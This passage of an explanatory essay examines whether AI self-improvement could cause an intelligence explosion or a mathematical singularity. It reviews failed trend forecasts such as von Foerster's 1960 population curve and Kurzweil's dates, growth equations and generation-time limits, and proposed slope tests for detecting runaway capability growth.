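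Benthall argues that software has limits of its own. He treats prediction as an essential part of intelligence. A system can make its predictive calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only until it reaches the limits of its hardware. Better data would also improve its predictions, but that has to come from the outside world. He concludes that purely algorithmic self-improvement could not produce an explosion. But he does not estimate how far real systems are from these limits, and they may still have a lot of room to improve.

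His point about data is more serious. A drug trial takes time, however clever the scientist who designed it. AI research is unusual because many of its experiments run on computers. Its need for data is therefore largely a need for computing power, and the two-sided demand on efficiency applies again.

### The burden of proof in 2026

Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs correspondingly strong evidence, because fast growth so often levels off. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. The comparison is fair because population growth is also a feedback loop, in which more people have more children, and that loop still weakened.

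Some proponents make a more extraordinary claim than others. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold if it doubled every two years, and he regards exponential growth as often too slow for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers would accept twenty years, because "soon after" in his argument can mean within decades. An argument against an explosion that takes months therefore doesn't refute his version. Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth still apply to it, because a thousandfold increase requires ten doublings in a row.

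Sceptics can also say that no AI system has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement. Read strictly, this claim still held in 2026. Zhang and colleagues judged that no deployed system had convincingly become better at improving itself, and Anthropic wrote in June that AI could not yet develop its own successor alone. But AI was already contributing to its own improvement, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code.

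The lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence against a runaway than it looks. Good and Chalmers predict an explosion only after machines become better than people at designing machines, so their prediction hasn't failed if that hasn't happened yet. The lack of a demonstration is stronger evidence against another possibility Chalmers mentions, in which a system well below human level starts the process because it happens to be good at improving itself. His example was Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a theoretical design that nobody had implemented when Chalmers was writing.

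A fairer test would follow several generations of AI, each designed mainly by the one before, and measure every gain on the same scale. Rapidly diminishing returns would soon be visible. In Chalmers's example, the gain falls from 10 percent to 2.5 percent by the third generation, although confirming the drop would take precise measurements. Three equal gains in a row would offer some support for a runaway, but little evidence about the forty-ninth gain. Evidence against a runaway could therefore arrive much sooner than evidence that one would continue.

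### Where would a runaway start?

Chalmers starts his chain with the first AI+. If no sharp boundary separates AI+ from lesser systems, he says, the chain can start with any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator. This makes the argument more robust, since it does not depend on which machine comes first, but it also means that two people could accept every premise and date the start of the explosion years apart.

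Bostrom's crossover is easier to locate in principle, because it is the point at which the AI supplies more than half of the optimization power. In practice, someone would have to weigh a thousand small improvements an AI made to a program against one decision a person made about what to build. Even after the crossover, progress might not accelerate, because recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further, might be rising too.

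The clearest candidate for a testable milestone is the starting point in Forethought's paper, AI that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. A company could test this by giving the AI complete projects and comparing the results with those of its staff. Whether a runaway followed would depend on which side was right about growth.

| After full automation | What observers would see | What a judge could date |
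|---|---|---|
| Returns diminish quickly | A burst of progress, then a slowdown | The automation, but no runaway |
| One bottleneck stays fixed | A jump to a faster but steady pace | The jump |
| Gains stay proportionate and generations equally long | Exponential growth | The automation; the curve has no special point |
| Gains stay proportionate and generations get shorter | Shorter and shorter doubling times | An agreed number of shorter doublings, some time after the start |

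Only the last row is a runaway in the sense of self-sustaining acceleration. Chalmers treats ever-shorter design cycles as a separate process, a "speed explosion", which could happen with or without an intelligence explosion. A judge would therefore need to track both the size of each gain and the time it took.

The argument might also never be tested. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to a singularity is motivation, for instance if people choose not to build the next system or stop others from building it. If governments halted the work just after full automation, a milestone for full automation could be met while his conclusion remained untested, because he claimed only that superintelligence would follow if nobody intervened.

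## What became of forecasts that gave it a date?

Some forecasters have dated the singularity by extending a past trend. One of those dates, Friday 13 November 2026, has just passed. It comes from the population model that Thorstad uses as a warning. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published that model in *Science* in November 1960. Kurzweil's date is 2045. A 2020 model of the world economy by the economist David Roodman gives 2047 as the median date for infinite output.

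### The population curve of 1960

In the simplest model of population growth, the yearly increase equals the population multiplied by a growth rate. Biologists often assume this rate falls as a population becomes crowded, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors assumed that for humans the rate rises as the population grows. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at protecting and feeding itself, and might grow faster.

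They fitted this model to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and got

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. Because the exponent is almost 1, this is very nearly the curve 1/x again, with x as the time left until N becomes infinite in late 2026. The authors gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the exact Friday was showmanship.

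The curve typically missed their 24 population estimates by about 7 percent. Decades later, *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* still called the equation "extremely accurate" for the years up to 1958. But the fit depends on the estimates used for the distant past. For the year 1, the formula gives about 95 million people, while modern estimates start at around 170 million. The formula's creators pointed out that it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

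They also calculated that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. This shows that the trend had long been stable but not that it would continue, and all three forecasts would have failed together.

### When the fit failed

The table compares the formula, evaluated at the start of each year, with the United Nations' current mid-year estimates.

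| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Growth rate the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.5% a year |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 3.7% a year |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | 14% a year |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.23 | 53% a year |

By 1 July 2026 the formula gives about 480 billion people. The UN estimate for that day was 8.3 billion, with growth of 0.83 percent a year, according to Sada El-Balad's *الإحصاء يعلن وصول سكان مصر لـ 108.6 مليون نسمة* (2026). Even if the final date moves 5.5 years later to allow for the margin of error, and the rest of the formula stays the same, it gives about 25 billion for 2025, three times the real figure.

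For about three decades, though, the population stayed above the forecast curve. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern found that the population began to fall behind around 1993, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead at the halfway point in 1994. The difference hardly matters, because the curve and current estimates both put the population close to 5.6 billion at that time, and revisions to the estimates could easily move the crossing by a year.

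The dates when the population passed each further billion show the change more clearly. The actual dates below come from TRT Haber's *Türkiye, dünyanın en kalabalık 18. ülkesi oldu* (2026).

| World population | Date on the curve | Real date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1989 | 1987 |
| 6 billion | 1996 | 1999 |
| 7 billion | 2000 | 2011 |
| 8 billion | 2003 | 2022 |

On the curve, each billion takes less time than the last. In reality, each one took 11 or 12 years, which is closer to linear growth than to exponential growth, let alone growth that reaches infinity.

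The growth rate departed from the model before the total population did. The model requires the rate to keep rising, but the actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and fell below the required rate during the 1970s. The total took roughly another twenty years to drop below the curve because the population had built up a lead. Someone checking only the total in 1987 would have thought the model still worked, although its main assumption had already failed.

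The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The picture changed mainly because people began having fewer children. Global fertility is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to UA.News, which also says von Foerster failed to foresee longer lives and the sharp fall in child mortality. Both of those changes increase population, so they explain the shortfall from his forecast only if parents choose smaller families when they expect their children to survive.

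UA.News understates how extreme the 1960 model was by calling it exponential. Exponential growth of 2 percent a year from 1960 would have produced only about 11 billion people by 2026.

### What the authors meant by the date

According to the paper's subtitle, population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Growth did not continue that way, so the conditional forecast was never tested. The authors were also arguing for birth control. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe people would multiply to infinity. He wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level, and thought heavy taxes on families with more than two children might help.

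Readers at the time could not tell how serious von Foerster was. He had trained as a magician in Austria, MacEachern writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, and he defended the article in print without ever admitting to a joke. He sent *Science* a withering reply to a letter that turned out to be a joke, and had to rewrite the reply before publication. MacEachern also connects the paper with von Foerster's serious work in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. On this reading, if people were clever enough to escape famine and disease, they would have to limit population growth deliberately, because nothing outside them would stop it.

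The paper made one unconditional forecast. Its authors were confident that technology would continue to feed people for at least three more generations, while followers of Thomas Malthus expected food to run out. Popular Science judges that the authors were right that human ingenuity would keep the world "mostly fed". The curve that made them famous was wrong.

A warning like theirs is hard to judge even after its date passes, because people may have acted on it. At a conference held in Vienna for the predicted date, researchers debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). Fertility fell for many reasons, and nobody knows how much such warnings contributed.

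### Kurzweil's charts and dates

Kurzweil charted breakthroughs from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each breakthrough happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the time by the same factor. The points lie close to a straight line, from waits of hundreds of millions of years down to a few decades or less. Kurzweil takes this as evidence for accelerating returns, with biological evolution leading smoothly into technology.

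Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a forecast of the price of computing in *The Singularity Is Near*, not from that line. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations a second, and humanity as a whole about 10^26. By the mid-2040s, he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10^26 calculations a second. A trillion dollars of spending in a year would then buy a billion such machines, which together would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains today. He considers this change profound enough to call the singularity.

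Kurzweil did not expect a mathematical singularity, and the philosopher Toby Ord confirms in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that double exponential growth never reaches infinity. The date 2045 therefore depends on Kurzweil's choice of a billion as the threshold. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, a threshold of a million would move the date ten years earlier.

The computing forecasts can be checked, although their units are loosely defined. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy 10^16 calculations a second by about the early 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card with a launch price of $2,000 in 2025, performs about 10^14 calculations a second at standard 32-bit precision and about 3 × 10^15 at the very low precision that Nvidia advertises for AI. Per thousand dollars, the card falls short of the forecast by a factor of about 200 on the first measure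 and about 6 on the second. The forecast was too early on both measures, but how early depends on what counts as a calculation.

His other date, 2029, is for a computer that passes the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil made a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor in 2002. Under the rules, three judges interview the computer and three people for two hours each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and must also rank high enough when the judges order the four candidates by how human they seem.

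The length of the interviews matters. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes. The bet has a deadline, a procedure and judges, so it is the most testable of Kurzweil's forecasts. It would settle whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, but not whether machines were about to transform human life, which he expects by 2045. He kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

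### How the breakthroughs were chosen

An author who chooses the breakthroughs can also determine, perhaps unintentionally, how far apart they are. Kurzweil replied that the line does not depend on his choices. He printed a second chart combining fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Its points were more scattered but showed the same trend.

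Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, had collected such lists and grouped their events into 28 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil also used but interpreted differently. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis argued that natural growth follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and later levels off. He had fitted both an exponential and an S-shaped curve to the milestones. On the S-shaped curve, change was fastest around the end of the twentieth century and would slow afterwards.

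Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but he argues that the overall trend continues because a new technology takes over when an old one levels off, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. This is a fair description of computing so far, but the argument depends on another replacement always being available.

Modis's exponential fit predicted several more milestones of comparable importance by about 2020, while his S-shaped curve put the next one in the 2030s. But nobody agreed in advance on what would count as a milestone, so a supporter of the exponential could count smartphones, gene editing and chatbots, while a supporter of the S-curve could treat all three as consequences of the computer and the discovery of DNA's structure.

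Using many lists does not remove a bias that all their compilers share. People know more about recent events and tend to divide recent history more finely. Suppose a historian names one great event from a thousand years ago, one from a hundred years ago and one from ten years ago. The gaps are 900 years and 90 years, so events seem to come ten times faster, but only because the historian chose one event for each tenfold stretch of time. A historian who followed the same rule in 1900 would have found history accelerating towards 1900.

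In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a series of major events in which the intervals kept halving, converging around 2040. He then warned that the pattern might only reflect how people remember the past. A better test would use a quantity with a fixed definition, such as the price of a specified computation, or a list of events chosen by rules that people had agreed on before looking at the dates.

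### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman avoided the problem of choosing events by modelling a single quantity, gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses estimates going back about twelve thousand years. Growth was extremely slow for most of that time and much faster in recent centuries. In his model, as in von Foerster's, a larger total can bring a higher growth rate. Greater output supports more people and more investment, which lead to more ideas and still greater output.

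His main addition was chance. Wars, plagues and lucky inventions push the model's economy off its path and affect everything that follows, so a simulation produces many possible futures instead of one curve with a single end date. Across these futures, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

Roodman wrote that if the long-run pattern continued, some kind of economic explosion would probably follow, most plausibly through AI, and that it could be very large without being infinite. He also read the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable over long periods and might rise sharply or collapse. When he added exhaustible natural resources to the model, it could produce a collapse as well as an explosion.

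For most of the period that Roodman's series covers, economic historians have no direct records of output, so they estimate it largely by multiplying the population by an income close to subsistence. Over those millennia, the series therefore mostly reflects population and does not independently support von Foerster's pattern.

World output grew at around 5 percent a year in the 1960s and has grown more slowly since. Roodman acknowledged that recent growth was below what his model predicted. The population model showed a similar early sign of failure, when the population growth rate stopped rising long before the total population fell behind the model's forecast.

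Supporters of an explosion have a plausible explanation for the slowdown. Extra output once led to more people, who produced more ideas, but this link broke when richer families began having fewer children. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, companies could restart the loop by spending output on chips and electricity to run more of them. But that depends on what AI can do, and twelve thousand years of economic history provide no evidence about it.

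### What an infinite result can show

Ord points out that physicists treat an infinite result as a sign that something they left out must take over before that point. The same applies to these forecasts, whether or not their dates are wrong.

The date is therefore the latest point at which the model can break down, and a poor estimate of when it will. Population growth peaked more than sixty years before von Foerster's deadline. Ord adds that a model can still be useful before it breaks down, if it fits better than equally simple alternatives over a large range. If an intelligence explosion followed such a curve through a thousandfold increase and then levelled off, the model would have correctly predicted an enormous change, even though growth never became infinite.

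The three forecasts differ in how well they can be checked before their dates arrive. The 1960 formula gave a population figure for every year and has clearly failed. Roodman's model gives a range of probable outputs for every future year, so forecasters can start scoring it well before 2047, although a single history will be only weak evidence about a range of probabilities. Kurzweil's bet will be settled by the end of 2029, and his computing forecasts could be checked if the unit were better defined. His claim that human life will be irreversibly transformed by 2045 remains open and still has no threshold for judging it.

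None of these curves can show what will end the trend. In 1960, the population's growth towards infinity might have ended through famine, compulsory limits on births, or millions of couples deciding to have only two children. The 24 population estimates used to calculate the date of doomsday were equally consistent with all three.

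## When does a feedback loop produce a mathematical singularity?

Von Foerster's population curve reached infinity because a larger population grew at a higher percentage rate. AI research might behave in a similar way, since a more capable AI could do more of the research that improves it. The simplest model of such a loop is

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the AI's capability or efficiency, t is time and k sets the pace. The growth exponent p measures how strongly improvement feeds on itself. When A doubles, the speed of improvement rises by a factor of 2^p. If p is 1, the speed also doubles, so the percentage growth rate stays the same and the growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the percentage rate rises as A rises. Von Foerster's curve has a p of almost exactly 2.

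### The date of infinity

To find when A becomes infinite, put everything that involves A on one side of the equation:

A^(−p) dA = k dt

Adding up both sides from the start, when A equals A0, gives

A0^(1−p) − A^(1−p) = k(p − 1)t

If p is above 1, the power 1 − p is negative, so A^(1−p) shrinks towards zero as A grows. The left side then approaches A0^(1−p), and A becomes infinite at

t* = A0^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

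Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year. For p = 1.5, t* is 1/(0.5 × 0.5), or 4 years. For p = 1.1, t* is 1/(0.5 × 0.1), or 20 years. For p = 1, there is no t*, and A doubles about every 17 months.

| p | A reaches 1,000 | A reaches 1 million | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 122 years | 3,996 years | Never |
| 1 | 13.8 years | 27.6 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 10.0 years | 15.0 years | 20 years |
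| 1.5 | 3.87 years | 3.996 years | 4 years |

With p = 1.5, A takes almost all of the four years to grow a thousandfold, then goes to infinity in less than seven weeks. With p = 1.1, A is still within 6 percent of the exponential curve after two years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had discussed such exponents with Vinge and Kurzweil, and was surprised that raising p from 1 to 2 was enough to produce a singularity. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) showed that lowering p toward 1 postpones the singularity but never removes it. Changing k also moves the date but doesn't affect whether a singularity occurs.

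Real growth does not have to follow the curve exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) treats t* as an upper bound. If A always grows at least as fast as kA^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than t*. If A grows no faster than kA^p, with p at 1 or less and k below some fixed limit, it never becomes infinite.

Some economists have argued that p must be exactly 1 for the growth of knowledge. If p were lower, knowledge would have started from nothing at a definite past date, and if p were higher, knowledge would become infinite at a definite future date. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, replies that a simplified model of a complex process does not have to hold for all time.

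### When AI supplies the labour

The growth equation also follows from a standard economic model of research, which Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The number λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above 0 because good ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the power of A is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

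With AI researchers, the labour can grow along with the technology. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available for research. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

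Many recent papers instead use the returns ratio r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In Jones's model, each doubling of the number of researchers multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, and each doubling of A divides it by 2^β. Growth stays steady when these effects cancel out, which happens when A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of researchers, so r = λ/β. Therefore r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is also the condition for p to be above 1.

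The two numbers usually differ in size, since p = 1 + β(r − 1). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5 but p is only 1.1. With the starting values used above, A becomes infinite after 10 years in the first case and 20 in the second. In this model r therefore shows whether there will be a singularity, but not when.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend the condition to models with several feedback loops. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. For each route by which better algorithms speed up algorithmic progress, they multiply the elasticities along the route, then add up the results for all routes. Progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1. In the model with AI labour, the direct route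 contributes 1 − β and the route through AI researchers contributes λ, so the total is p. But elasticities can change. If experiments begin to run short of computing power, for example, better AI will speed up research by less than before, and the total may fall from above 1 to below it.

Ord points out that A in this model is efficiency, so the amount of AI labour explodes rather than its intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Nobody has yet modelled that properly.

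### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, all super-exponential growth leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of a power of A, and is not true of super-exponential growth in general. Suppose instead that

dA/dt = f(A)

where f can be any positive function. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the total time needed to reach infinity is

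t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to infinity

There is a singularity only if this total is finite.

Ord's main example is f(A) = A log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so the growth is super-exponential. But the rate rises by only a fixed amount each time A doubles. Later doublings therefore take roughly a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, as in the earlier example of growth that accelerates forever. If A starts at 2 and reaches 4 after a year, it squares every year. It reaches 16 after two years, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and more than four billion after five, but it is finite at every date.

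This kind of growth could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Kurzweil had made a similar argument in his discussion with Vinge and Moravec. He said that a network with twice as many users serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of the number of users.

Moravec explored how close growth could come to a singularity without reaching one. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) makes growth faster, but A stays finite. Squaring the logarithm in A log A produces a singularity. Ord considers the zone between exponential and singular growth narrow in models of this kind, since slightly stronger diminishing returns could push growth out of it. The zone becomes much wider once the model includes how long each turn of the feedback loop takes.

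### Improvement in generations

The equations so far assume that every tiny improvement speeds up research at once. In practice, developers have to finish and deploy an improved system before it can help with the next one. Capability then rises in steps:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

where n counts the generations. Take f(A) = A², starting from 1. In the continuous version, with time in years, A becomes infinite after one year. If each generation takes a year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. That is extremely fast, but only five generations fit into five years, and each one adds a finite amount. With a fixed generation time, the total is finite at every date, no matter how fast f grows.

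A singularity therefore requires the generations to get shorter. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- A grows beyond every limit if the generations continue forever.

If generation times shrink too slowly, the first condition fails and only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Very large gains in each generation cannot make up for this. If the second condition fails, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations.

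Two of Ord's examples show that whether a singularity occurs depends little on the size of the gains. In one, the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four generations, or just over two years, but it never becomes infinite because the generation times have no finite total. In the other, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. These times add up to about 100.6 years, so A becomes infinite then, even though it has only just passed 500 after a hundred years.

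Ord warns against using doubling time in place of generation time. If capability were squared once a year, each year would contain more doublings than the last, and the average doubling time would fall towards zero. But each pass through the loop would still take a year, so there would be no singularity.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) finds a related limit using a model with a delay. He defines a reproduction number, R, like the one used for infectious diseases, which measures how much an improvement in AI speeds up later research relative to how much harder that research has become. If R is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. More research effort can make them grow faster, but never by more than a factor of R per cycle. With an R of 2 and a six-month cycle, they could at most double every six months.

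A feedback loop can span more than one company. Suppose that in each cycle, an improvement at one company leads to a further improvement 0.6 times as large at that company and another 0.5 times as large at a rival that learns from it. Suppose also that the rival's improvements have the same effects on itself and on the first company. R is then 0.6 for each company alone, so the effects die away, but 1.1 for the two together, so the effects grow.

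### Solomonoff's doublings, with a floor

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff was one of the first to put AI labour into equations. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he assumed that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every four years, and that this progress would speed up in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. His model starts when AI is about as capable as a human scientist. From then on, people spend money at a steady rate on computers to run more artificial scientists.

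For any positive rate of spending, the number of scientists becomes infinite at a finite date. If the first year's money could buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community at the starting price, the number becomes infinite in about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. For the 11-year case, he expected at least hundredfold growth and compared the effect to a century of inventions arriving in one year.

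Ord gives a simpler version. AI researchers keep doubling the speed of computers, and they run on those computers themselves. After each doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, then half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

so speed becomes infinite at year 4.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new hardware. The table shows when each doubling ends.

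| Doublings | Speed | Year, without a floor | Year, with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 3.999996 | 7.75 |

The two versions are identical up to year 3.75. After that, the version with the floor doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth of sixteenfold a year. Shortening the floor to a month or a day would make the growth faster, but speed would still never become infinite.

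*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) examines how much each advance has to speed up the next to produce a singularity. In its model, computers produce new knowledge, and knowledge makes computers faster. Moravec first assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, but he considered this too optimistic because new ideas often make old ones obsolete. Knowledge still becomes infinite at a finite date under the much weaker assumption that computing power rises with the square of knowledge. If computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. But these equations are continuous, so they set no minimum generation time.

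### How an explosion would end

Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or machines could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already very short. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a finished model in seconds, but those gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades. AI could make many of these loops much faster, but each would probably reach a minimum duration.

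What a floor does to growth depends on how much each generation adds. If every generation multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential. If every generation adds the same amount, it becomes a straight line. Ord finds the exponential case plausible and divides a possible explosion into four phases:

| Phase | What happens | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential at human speed |
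| 1 | AI does more and more of it, and generation times fall | Super-exponential |
| 2 | AI does all of it, and generation times have reached their floor | Exponential at machine speed |
| 3 | Capability approaches a ceiling | Slows, then levels off |

The doublings in the last table cover phases 1 and 2. For phase 3, suppose the ceiling is about a million times the starting speed. The usual equation for growth that levels off is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. The second term is negligible at first, but it cancels half of the growth when A is half of K. In the example, this happens shortly before year 8, and growth fades soon after.

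Several limits could end an explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some facts, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Energy and materials are finite, and even the best possible silicon chip or neural network might be much less capable than other designs could be. Training data might lack the information needed for some skills. The process might also stall earlier because of some weakness in the system that started it. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an explosion would end in near-perfect rationality, or that all explosions would stop at the same level.

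Acceleration can end well before capability reaches a ceiling. In one of Burtsev's models, research becomes harder as AI nears the limit of a particular approach, and R always falls below 1 close enough to that limit. In his reference case, if R started at 2 and AI's contribution to research stayed constant, R would reach 1 halfway to the limit. After that, capability would keep rising, but the effects of each improvement would fade over successive cycles. A new approach to building AI could move the limit further away and restart the acceleration.

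### The danger of finite growth

Growth can be dangerous without a singularity. Ord's simplest example keeps the shape of the human growth curve but runs it ten times faster. Each year would then bring a decade of progress, leaving governments and safety researchers a tenth of the time to deal with each new capability.

With the three-month floor, speed eventually doubles eight times as fast as it did at the start. That is too slow for a singularity, but it would still compress two years of progress into three months. A floor this long is plausible for AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can take three months or more.

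Safety tests that only check whether capability becomes infinite would therefore miss most of the risk. Jafari and colleagues propose limits on electric power and computing that would provably keep capability finite, and they describe such proofs as a way to certify safety. But capability that doubles every three months would pass that test. They also propose controls that keep capability below a chosen level, which would give more protection if people could measure capability reliably and agree on the level.

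### "The singularity" as the name of an event

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity". Progress becomes infinite in only one of them, and he doubts that more than a few people find that one plausible. He complains that the name has led many people to assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole idea as physically impossible.

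One advantage of a mathematical singularity as a milestone is that people would not have to agree on a scale of intelligence. If a capability score becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm becomes infinite at the same date.

This only works if neither scale has a maximum. Suppose engineers measure how many tasks an AI completes, on average, between mistakes. If the AI stops making mistakes, this number becomes infinite, while the percentage of tasks it gets right only reaches 100. Ord compares this to the event horizon of a black hole. The equations first appeared to have a singularity there, but physicists later found that it came from their choice of coordinates. An AI could really reach an infinite score on a fixed set of tasks, but this would mean little more than that it got every task right.

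Researchers disagree on whether an intelligence explosion has to reach infinity. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic acceleration in which years of progress happen in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capability reaching infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that keeps speeding up without extra people or computing power from outside. The doublings with a three-month floor would be an intelligence explosion by Chan's definition but not by Cunningham's. They would also be self-sustaining acceleration, but only until the floor took effect.

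Someone could call any of several dates in that example the singularity. Doublings begin to get shorter at year 2 and reach their minimum length at year 3.5. If there is a ceiling at a million times the starting speed, the yearly gain is largest shortly before year 8. At year 4, when speed would have become infinite if doublings had no minimum length, the fifth doubling merely ends and the sixth begins, and both take three months.

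## Could measurements show that a runaway is under way?

In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is capability, A reaches infinity at a finite date only if p is above 1. If p could be measured from records of AI progress, a value above 1 would therefore be a warning of a mathematical singularity. Jafari and colleagues propose that companies and regulators run a test of this kind on benchmark scores and data-centre records.

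### The slope test

The test compares how capable AI is with how fast it is improving. If capability doubles and the speed of improvement rises 2.8-fold, p is 1.5, because 2^1.5 is about 2.8. On a chart of speed against capability, with both axes logarithmic, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is p:

p = d log(dA/dt) / d log A

The test has four steps:

1. Measure capability repeatedly on a fixed set of benchmarks, with the prompts and test questions published in advance.
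2. Calculate the speed of improvement between measurements.
3. Fit a straight line to the recent points on the logarithmic chart, and estimate the uncertainty of its slope.
4. Raise the alarm if the slope is above 1 by more than the chosen margin of error.

Jafari and colleagues would also log electric power, temperature, computing throughput, memory bandwidth and the amount of training data. They use some of these measurements to calculate a ceiling on how fast capability could rise. A slope above 1 counts as evidence of a runaway only if this ceiling is not already limiting progress. They certify a system as safe from a singularity if the test raises no alarm and the ceiling meets certain mathematical conditions.

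Calculating the ceiling requires knowing the most capability an AI can gain from each bit of information it processes. The paper treats this maximum as fixed. But better algorithms get more capability from the same computation, so a software intelligence explosion would raise the ceiling as it went along.

The certificate has another weakness, since a test can also stay silent because it has too little data. The paper gives a formula for the number of independent measurements needed:

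m = (z1 + z2)² σ² / (δ² τ²)

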